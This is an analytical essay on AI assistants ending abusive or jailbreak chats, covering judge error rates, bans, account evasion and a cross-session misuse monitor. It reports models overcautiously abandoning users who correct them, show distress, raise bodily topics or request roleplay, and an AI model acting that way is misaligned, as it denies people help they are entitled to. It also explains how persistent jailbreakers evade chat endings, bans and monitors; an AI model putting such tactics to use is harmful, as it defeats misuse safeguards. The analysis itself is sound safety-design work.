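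A developer can do much better with a less accurate judge if it has to reach the same verdict three times in a row before ending a chat. Suppose a million chats include 100 abusive ones, and each judgement is right about 90% of the abusive chats and wrong about 3% of the others, thirty times the first judge's error rate. Acting on a single judgement would wrongly end nearly 30,000 chats and rightly end 90. Requiring three reduces the chance of wrongly ending an ordinary chat to 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03, or 27 in a million. The judge then ends about 73 of the abusive chats and about 27 others, so about 73% of the endings are justified.

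Expressed as odds, the chance that a randomly chosen chat is abusive is 1 to 9,999. The judge is 30 times as likely to flag an abusive chat as an ordinary one (90% against 3%), so each flag multiplies the odds by 30. After three flags, the odds are 27,000 to 9,999, or 2.7 to 1.

That still falls short of the standard in the first example. If a wrongful ending is 50 times as bad as a wasted reply, the odds need to be at least 50 to 1. Assuming that every ordinary chat would have turned productive and no abusive one would, three verdicts justify an ending only if *L* is below 2.7. A fourth verdict raises the odds to 81 to 1, which is enough, but the judge then misses about a third of the abusive chats.

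The assumed rate of abusive chats matters as much as the judge's accuracy. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a guess, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the real rate. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, about 47% of endings would be justified after two verdicts and 96% after three.

### Repeated judgements in one chat are not independent

All of this assumes that each verdict is independent of the last, but verdicts within one chat aren't, because the judge reads nearly the same transcript each time. If it mistakes a playwright's shouting for abuse at the fourth message, it will probably make the same mistake at the fifth and sixth, because the fourth message is still in the transcript and the later messages contain more shouting.

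The false exits that Ensign and colleagues found are some evidence of this. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to confirm its choice caught fewer than one in ten of them, even when the model could reason first, whereas random answers would have caught about half. The model was evidently prone to misreading the confirmation question in the same way as the first one.

In the example, if the first verdict on an ordinary chat still has a 3% chance of being wrong, but the chance of another wrong verdict after each wrong one is 10%, wrongful endings rise from 27 to about 300, and the share of endings that are justified drops from 73% to about 20%. If that chance is 50%, there are about 7,500 wrongful endings and only 1% of all endings are justified, which is worse than the result with the single accurate judge.

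Asking the same model the same question three times adds little. Redirecting the user between judgements helps because their reply gives the model new evidence. If Claude asks the playwright what the shouting is for and the playwright replies with the scene, Claude can take the scene into account in its next judgement.

A developer could also add a second judge that doesn't share the first one's mistakes, such as a classifier with different training. Ensign and colleagues ask whether a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, could first check for signs that the model would leave the conversation if it could. The probe would take little compute, and a slower check would follow only when it found something. They haven't tested this, and a probe that reads the same model may share some of its errors.

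### Exits that come too early

Real models make systematic mistakes, unlike the random ones in the example above. Ensign and colleagues describe several patterns that they think developers should not reinforce.

One is Qwen2.5-7B's tendency to leave after a user accurately corrects it. The model explained that ending the chat "prevents the user from relying on potentially inaccurate information". But the correction raises *p*, because the model can use the right answer to give a productive reply. The explanation may also not be the real cause, since models don't reliably report their own reasons.

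Strong emotion can also trigger an exit. Messages in capital letters, mental health concerns and a discussion of writer's block made some models leave. Qwen's stated reason was trouble handling such an emotional topic. These exits neglect *L*, because a person who writes in distress may lose far more from a closed chat than someone with a question about spreadsheets. A model that leaves when a user gets upset will leave the people who most need an answer.

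Some models end conversations about subjects they treat as "gross". Many of these subjects are ordinary biological functions, and Ensign and colleagues point out that users could feel ashamed of them if the model leaves. Someone who asks about a smelly discharge after surgery is not being hostile or asking for anything harmful, so *c* is close to zero and the model has no reason to leave, whatever *p* is.

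In a less obvious example, models sometimes left when a user asked them to play a character or switch between several, even without a jailbreak. Ensign and colleagues suggest that the models associate roleplay with jailbreaks and have become suspicious of it in general. If so, the models are failing to account for how many roleplay requests are innocent, which is most of them even if jailbreaks often involve roleplay.

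More redirections would help with some of these errors but not others. A user in distress may still be distressed after four redirections, and a patient will still have the same symptom. Their replies are unlikely to correct the model's error, because the error is about the subject, not the user. Developers would have to correct this in training or state in the instructions that these subjects never justify an ending.

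Ensign and colleagues cite a concern that training a model to be helpful may suppress signs of distress that would otherwise lead it to leave. Training a model never to abandon a user could also overcorrect, making it as poorly calibrated as Qwen but in the opposite direction.

### Why insults can't be the test

If the first insult or swear word ended the chat, about a third of the people in Searchable's panel would have lost at least one chat in a year. That makes a single insult a poor trigger, even though it is easy to detect.

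Searchable is a vendor, and the share depends heavily on the method. heise online's *Men insult AI bots* describes a German survey by the industry association Bitkom in which only 6% of 1,005 respondents said they had ever insulted a chatbot. Some respondents may have forgotten or not admitted it, and Searchable counts even a single swear word. But even 6% is far too many people for a measure that Anthropic reserves for extreme cases.

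Searchable also looked at what happened after users complained about an answer, which gives a rough idea of *p*. According to Tom's Guide, the chatbot's next reply resolved 24% of the complaints that contained abusive language and 35% of those that didn't. TechRadar's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* reports that by the end of the conversation, the chatbot had resolved 31% of the complaints with swearing and 41% of those without. 35% of the complaints with swearing and 24% of those without remained unresolved, which leaves about a third of each group in neither category.

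A 24% chance that the next reply will fix the problem is twelve times the 2% threshold. Ending the chat then would make sense only if a wrongful ending were at most about three times as bad as a wasted reply.

These figures have weaknesses. An AI model decided whether each complaint had been resolved, and a resolved complaint isn't quite the same as a productive chat. People may also swear more when their problem is harder to solve, so the insult itself may not have reduced the chance of success. But *p* would have to be wrong by a factor of twelve to reach the threshold, and none of these problems seems large enough to cause that.

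Most of the insults also had little to do with harmful requests. According to the Russian technology site CNews (2026), a Searchable spokesperson told The Register that only 8% of the abusive messages came immediately after the chatbot had refused outright or lectured the user about safety. About half followed a mistake by the chatbot, so a model that ended chats over insults would often end them after its own errors.

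Insults still have some value as evidence. If a user answers every offer of help with another insult, the model has less and less reason to expect a change and should lower *p* accordingly. The model should judge by how the user responds to the offers, so an insult that comes with the missing spreadsheet column counts as a good response.

### A fixed count, the model's judgement or a timeout

The simplest rule a developer could adopt is to count refusals and close the chat at, say, the fourth. Users could learn the rule in advance, and software could apply it without relying on the model's judgement. The table applies this rule and two alternatives to the three users from the previous section.

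| | Close after four refusals | Leave it to the model's judgement | Timeouts that get longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna, who swears over a broken formula | Stays open, since Claude never refuses her | Stays open, unless the model is over-eager and leaves when she corrects it | At worst, a short pause in the middle of her work |
| Martin, who wants bomb quantities for a thriller | Closes at the fourth refusal, before he can ask about forensic laboratories | Stays open while he might still move on | A pause after the warning, then longer ones if he repeats the request |
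| Neil, who enjoys being cruel | Stays open if he only insults Claude, since there is nothing to refuse | Closes once he has rejected the alternatives | Pauses that lengthen, then a closed chat |

The count does badly with Neil, the user Anthropic's rule on cruelty targets. It can also punish people for the model's mistakes. If a nurse asks 200 questions about medicines in one chat, and the model has a 2% chance of wrongly refusing each one, she would get four refusals on average. These errors also aren't independent, because a model that has misread her purpose once may keep misreading it.

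A count also doesn't reflect how much is at stake. The refusals that provoked abuse in Searchable's data mostly concerned images, often of real people or celebrities, and lyrics in the style of a particular artist. Someone who tries four wordings to get a song may be annoying, but refusing again does almost no harm.

Users would also soon learn to work around a fixed number of refusals. They could stop at the third refusal, or slip in a harmless question if that resets the count. Ensign and colleagues cite the general worry that users may learn to avoid triggering an exit without behaving any better.

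The model's judgement is more flexible. It can tell a new question from a reworded old one and consider what the user would lose. But it also causes the over-eager exits, and a developer can't fully check it in advance, because the prompts that make a model leave change with how the developer offers the exit. Anthropic's approach for Claude is a compromise in which the model judges whether any hope is left, but only after the required redirections.

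A count of failed redirections is more useful as a minimum than as a trigger. If a developer forbids ending a chat before three redirections have failed, the model can't end it the first time a patient mentions a symptom. Above that minimum, the model can continue the chat as long as it seems worth saving.

Graded measures, such as the lengthening blocks in Auren, reduce *L*. A wrongful ten-minute block harms the user much less than a permanent one, so the model can act on weaker evidence.

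Suppose a wrongful timeout does 3 units of harm and a wrongful ending does 50, with *c* still at 1. The thresholds are then 25% and 2%. For the 100 hostile users in the first example, the model could pause the chat after one failed redirection and close it only after six. The pause also gives the model more evidence, since someone who comes back ten minutes later and apologises is probably not Neil. After a break, the model is also less likely to misjudge a passing mood again.

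The rarity of abuse is still a problem with timeouts, though. A judge whose verdicts are right only 8% of the time should not impose even a short timeout unless a wrongful one does less than about a tenth as much harm as another wasted reply to an abuser. A developer therefore still needs some form of repeated evidence before the first timeout.

If a timeout covers only one chat, an abusive user can open another during the pause. A timeout on the whole account, as in Auren, prevents this, but one imposed by mistake also interrupts the user's other work. Ensign and colleagues suggest starting with a timeout on the single chat and extending it to the account later. Anthropic has not described a timeout of this kind for Claude. After warning a user in the chat, Claude can only redirect again or close the thread permanently.

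A graded system also needs a way to tell mild cases from severe ones. Ensign and colleagues leave this for future research, and they aren't sure that anyone can measure how strong a model's preference for leaving is. In Auren the model picks the length of the block, so it can misjudge the length as well as the need for a block. A developer could limit the damage by capping the first timeout at a few minutes. Ten minutes means little to Hanna, but it could matter a lot to someone who has just written that they want to die. A ban on ending chats with people at imminent risk would therefore have to cover pauses too.

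## Does ending a chat stop a persistent jailbreaker?

When Anthropic released Claude's ability to end chats in August 2025, Engadget suggested in *Anthropic's Claude AI now has the ability to end 'distressing' conversations* that it "could be the beginning of the end for the AI jailbreaking community". Jackson (2025), in *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’*, wrote more cautiously that it could complicate hackers' efforts.

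Anthropic described the ability to end chats as mainly a welfare measure that also has "broader relevance to model alignment and safeguards". It did not explain that relevance or promise that the feature would stop persistent jailbreakers.

Both articles also mention that the user can start a new chat immediately or edit an earlier message in the closed one. Ending a chat may discourage someone making a casual attempt, but it will hardly slow down a persistent jailbreaker unless the company links the ended chat to what the same person does next.

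### New chats and branches

Claude usually can't see the earlier refusals or the warning in a new chat, so under the last-resort rule it has to go through all the steps again. If those steps are three failed redirections and a separate warning, the user gets at least four replies in every new chat before Claude can close it.

A branch is different because it keeps everything before the edited message. Suppose Claude ends a chat at the twentieth message and the user edits the eighteenth. Claude then reads the first 17 messages and the edited one, but not what originally followed. If the long conversation had already weakened Claude's safeguards, most of that effect remains.

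The best safety argument for ending chats is that it cuts long, deteriorating conversations short, but branching undoes much of that benefit. The earlier example used invented failure rates of 1% for the first ten attempts in a chat and 3% for later ones. A new chat would bring the rate back to 1%, while a branch from the eighteenth attempt would leave it at 3%.

Users can edit a message after either an ending or an ordinary refusal, so an ending only stops them from continuing from the last message. A jailbreaker would probably want to abandon the transcript by then anyway, because it is full of refusals and contains a warning.

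Anthropic lets users branch from earlier messages in an ended chat so that they don't lose long conversations, even though jailbreakers can do the same. It could compromise by letting users branch only from a point before the first request that Claude refused. Someone planning a novel would then usually keep most of their work. But a jailbreaker's early messages may look harmless, so the jailbreaker could keep those too, and if Claude mistakenly refused a request in the first week, the novelist could lose nearly everything.

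Anthropic could also add a note to the branch recording that Claude ended an earlier version and why, much as OpenAI carries safety summaries from one chat to another. Users whose chats Claude had ended by mistake would get the note too. Anthropic has not described doing either.

### Attempts that Claude does not notice

Even if users couldn't branch or start again, ending chats would miss the jailbreaks that matter most, the ones that work without Claude noticing. Claude ends a chat over harmful requests only after it has recognised them and refused several times.

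Suppose a user makes 100 jailbreak attempts, of which Claude refuses 99 and answers one. Claude will end only chats in which it was refusing, where the user was getting nothing harmful. Ending a chat blocks only later attempts in that chat, and the user can make those in another one.

A finding by Ensign and colleagues partly counters this argument. Small jailbroken models left the conversation without refusing in up to 34% of benchmark cases, so an exit tool might stop some jailbreak attempts that refusals miss.

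Ending the chat keeps a harmful answer from the user only if the model does so before writing it. Even if the model ended the chat in 34% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, and always before answering, a 1% success rate would fall only to 0.66%. The user would need about 152 attempts on average instead of 100.

The 34% is also the highest figure from an experiment on small models. Claude couldn't leave as readily, because its current rules require it to try several redirections first. Anthropic could let Claude leave sooner when it suspects a jailbreak, but Claude might then also end innocent roleplay.

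A classifier that reads the model's reply is a better way to catch a jailbreak that the main model missed, because it can block an answer that the main model did not refuse to give.

### Repeated attempts with no memory between chats

If earlier failures don't affect later attempts, ending chats only delays a user, and not by much. Suppose Tom, who wanted the scam email, has a 1% chance of success with each attempt. He will need 100 attempts on average, which will take about three hours and 20 minutes if each takes two minutes.

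Suppose Claude ends every chat after ten failed attempts and Tom needs half a minute to open another. On average, Claude will end about nine and a half chats before he succeeds, which adds less than five minutes. His chance of eventually succeeding is still 100%, as long as he never stops trying.

Ending chats matters more if Tom might give up. His chance of success within one ten-attempt chat is about 9.6%, so he fails 90.4% of the time. If he has a 30% chance of giving up whenever Claude closes a chat, he succeeds in about 26% of cases overall:

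0.096 / (0.096 + 0.904 × 0.3) ≈ 0.26

That would be a large effect. But Tom might also have given up after ten refusals in a chat that stayed open, and nobody has published a measurement of how much difference ending the chat makes. The press claims may be right about casual jailbreakers, but persistent ones, almost by definition, open another chat.

### When each failure risks a ban

The outcome changes if the company remembers Tom's failures. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *b* the chance that a failed attempt gets his account banned. On each attempt, one of three things happens:

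- Tom succeeds, with probability *s*.
- He fails and the company bans him, with probability (1 − *s*) × *b*.
- He fails without a ban and tries again, with probability (1 − *s*) × (1 − *b*).

When he tries again, he is in the same position as at the start. His overall chance of success, *P*, must therefore satisfy:

*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)*P*

Solving for *P* gives:

*P* = *s* / (*s* + *b* − *sb*)

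With *s* = 1% and *b* = 5%, this is 0.01 / 0.0595, or about 17%. A user who was certain to succeed eventually now fails about five times in six. The table shows the results for other values.

| Chance of a ban per failed attempt (*b*) | *s* = 0.1% | *s* = 1% | *s* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 84% |
| 5% | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 5% | 21% |

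When the model's failure rate and the chance of a ban are both small, the result depends almost entirely on the ratio between them. Halving the failure rate therefore helps about as much as doubling the chance of a ban. It also avoids the main drawback of more bans, which is that the company will ban more people by mistake.

Companies probably don't ban people at random. If a company instead banned an account at its twentieth failed attempt, the average point at which a 5% risk leads to a ban, Tom would succeed 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). Using a fixed limit instead of a random risk therefore makes little difference here.

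The assumption that *s* is constant matters more, because Tom may get better with practice and the developer may fix the weaknesses he is using. If he finds a jailbreak that works half the time, he has a 95% chance of success before a ban, even if *b* is 5%.

A persistent jailbreaker may use a jailbreak that someone else found. In a 2026 post on Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic proposes a draft scale that rates a jailbreak as more severe when it works on many tasks, takes little skill to use and is easy to obtain. A user who arrives with such a jailbreak may succeed on the first message, before there are any failed attempts to count.

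The formula also assumes that one success is enough. That is true of a scam email, but other projects need many answers. Suppose someone has a jailbreak that works 90% of the time and needs 30 answers. Each failure has a 5% chance of leading to a ban, and each success has a 2% chance because the company may notice it afterwards. They would get all 30 answers a little under half the time. Account sanctions are more useful against long projects than against single harmful requests because the risk of a ban adds up.

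### New accounts and lost time

A ban stops Tom only if he can't get another account. If he can, and the company doesn't connect it with the old one, he gets a new 17% chance with each account. With two accounts he succeeds about 31% of the time, with five about 60%, and with ten about 84%. With unlimited accounts he is again certain to succeed, after losing about five accounts on average.

The company then has to make those five accounts slow to replace. If opening a new account takes two minutes, the bans delay Tom by ten minutes. If it takes two days because he has to verify an identity, they delay him by ten days, and he may decide to write the email himself.

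*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring bans in this way. It describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of serious misuse low. The developer hires a red team to try to defeat the safeguards and records how long the team needs to get answers to a set of harmful requests.

The main test simulates bans, because constant real ones would interrupt the red team's search and make the results less stable. The red team is told when a ban would have happened, and time is added to its score. A separate team tries to get past the identity checks for new accounts, and its results determine how much time each ban should add.

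The developer then estimates how far the safeguards slow down a harmful project. If someone needs *r* answers and could use *Q* of them a day, the project would take *r* / *Q* days without safeguards. With safeguards it takes:

*r* / *Q* + *E*(*r*)

*E*(*r*) is the time spent evading the safeguards for *r* requests. Someone who needs 60 answers and can use ten a day would need six days without safeguards, or 46 days if evading the safeguards takes another 40. The developer also asks experts how long such people are likely to persist, to estimate how many would give up.

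On this measure, ending chats adds a few minutes to *E*(*r*), while bans could add days or weeks. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and bans them if they continue. A person reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities. The safeguards in the example don't include ending chats.

The researchers call this a toy model with very uncertain numbers. They also say their argument is hard to make when a few requests could do serious harm, which is when a jailbreaker needs only one lucky attempt.

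### What Anthropic prohibits and enforces

After Claude ends a chat, Anthropic lets users open a new one or edit a message, and neither in itself breaks its usage policy. A user who keeps trying to jailbreak Claude is still violating the policy, which prohibits jailbreaking without Anthropic's authorisation wherever it happens.

The policy also forbids people from creating several accounts to avoid detection or get around Claude's guardrails. A banned user may not use a new or existing account, and nobody else may give them access. Anthropic may sanction an account as soon as it suspects a violation.

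Anthropic's help page lists repeated violations as one reason for a ban and explains how to appeal. People banned under the usage policy can still log in to export their data, so they don't necessarily lose their conversations.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that 11.4 million accounts were banned between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (August 2025 edition).

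Anthropic's figures for banned accounts don't show how often it catches jailbreakers. The 2026 total covers violations of several policies, including the policy on which countries may use Claude, with no separate number for jailbreaking. The 2025 edition described only violations of the usage policy, so the later total may include more kinds of bans. Claude has also gained users, and many of the banned accounts may have come from automated sign-ups.

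Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. The share of mistaken bans could be much higher, because many people won't bother to appeal when they can open another account or use another assistant.

OpenAI also bans groups of connected accounts. In August 2026, it banned a set of ChatGPT accounts used in an influence campaign, according to Fortune's *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts* (2026). This was not a case of repeated jailbreaking, but it shows that a company can act on several accounts together.

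### Getting round a ban

Companies don't always recognise a banned user who comes back. According to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), OpenAI banned a user in June 2025 after an automated system flagged the account and a person reviewed it. OpenAI discovered her second account only after police named her as the person who had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

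OpenAI told the Canadian government that a user it had reviewed and banned had evaded its systems for keeping banned users from opening new accounts, and it promised to improve those systems. AP's report does not mention jailbreaking, but the case shows that an account ban can fail to keep someone out. A company is even less likely to recognise someone whose only record is an ended chat.

Stronger identity checks would make bans harder to evade. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which studied defences that keep a record for each user, notes that a determined person could rotate between accounts. This takes effort, because each account may need its own payment method or verification, and the switching may look unusual to the company. The paper suggests that companies consider stricter payment or identity checks so that people can't treat accounts as disposable.

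Identity checks affect everyone. People ask assistants about their health, debts and marriages, and some would not if they had to show identification first. Others have no suitable documents. A company could require strict checks only for its most capable models or for features that people could seriously misuse, and leave ordinary chat open to anyone with an email address.

### Detection across chats and accounts

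A company can also look for the attempts themselves, whichever account they come from. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this while the requests are still coming in. An ordinary monitor reads one conversation at a time, so it can miss a harmful project that someone has spread over many accounts. The new monitor works in four steps:

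1. A standard monitor gives each new request a score from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks, along with the conversation so far.
2. The system converts that text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses this to group it with similar requests from any user.
3. Each group stores its most suspicious examples.
4. If the new request looks suspicious enough, or its group has collected enough moderately suspicious examples, a language model reads them together and decides whether to allow the request.

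Only a few requests reach the last step, so about 99% of traffic sees almost no delay.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated cyberattacks hidden in ordinary traffic. With 100 ordinary conversations for each harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of the ordinary conversations, and a standard monitor with the same error rate caught 55%. With ten ordinary conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87%, compared with 75% for the standard monitor at a similar error rate.

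The monitor also helped with jailbreaks, though it was not designed for them. Six testers spent two months trying to defeat it and produced more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. People who try to jailbreak a model tend to reuse variations of the same attempt, so the monitor could connect a tester's attempts even after the tester switched IDs.

The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the rate rose early on but then stopped increasing. In this experiment, a longer chat gave the monitor little extra evidence, and the useful information came from comparing chats. A user who repeats the attempt in a new chat after the first one is ended gives the monitor more chats to compare.

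The results come from testers with inside knowledge of the system and from one simulated mixture of traffic, so they can't be used to estimate how many real jailbreakers a company would catch. Brown and colleagues say that a determined attacker can still hide some of the evidence, and that the monitor's advantage narrows when ordinary traffic is very large. In actual use, ordinary traffic is probably much more than 100 times larger than harmful traffic.

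False alarms are the other limit. If the 1.47% rate held for a million ordinary chats, the monitor would wrongly refuse something in about 14,700 of them. That may be acceptable if users can rephrase and continue, but it would be far too many if each one led to a ban. A flag from such a monitor should therefore only start a review.

Anthropic already connects evidence from different conversations, at least after the fact. Brown and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets, and Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic also lists "offline monitoring" among the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, but doesn't explain to what extent this covers patterns across one person's ordinary chats.

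### Do ended chats feed into detection?

No one, including Anthropic, has published whether the chats Claude ends feed into these systems. Anthropic didn't say in the original announcement whether an ended chat counts against the user's account, and the enforcement figures have no category for ended chats.

Linking ended chats to account suspensions would be easy, and it would give endings most of the value against jailbreakers that they now lack. If Anthropic reviewed every ended chat and suspended the account after 30% of them, and Tom had only one account, his chance of success would fall to about 26%, the same as when he had a 30% chance of giving up. Suspension has the advantage of not depending on his patience.

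Repeating a request after an ended chat is also better evidence of deliberate persistence than repeating it after a single refusal, because Claude should end a chat over a harmful request only after several redirections and a warning. Someone who opens a new chat a minute later with nearly the same request is unlikely to have misunderstood the answer.

A record of ended chats would still leave out the jailbreaks that worked, so a company that relied on it would learn mostly about unsuccessful jailbreakers. Claude would end some chats by mistake, and suspending those users as well would make the mistakes much worse. The software would also have to separate out the chats that Claude ended at the user's request.

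Because Claude warns users before ending a chat, a jailbreaker who knew that ended chats counted against their account could leave when the warning appeared, start a new chat, and never have one ended. To catch this, the company would have to record warnings too, including those given to people who then calmed down and carried on with their work.
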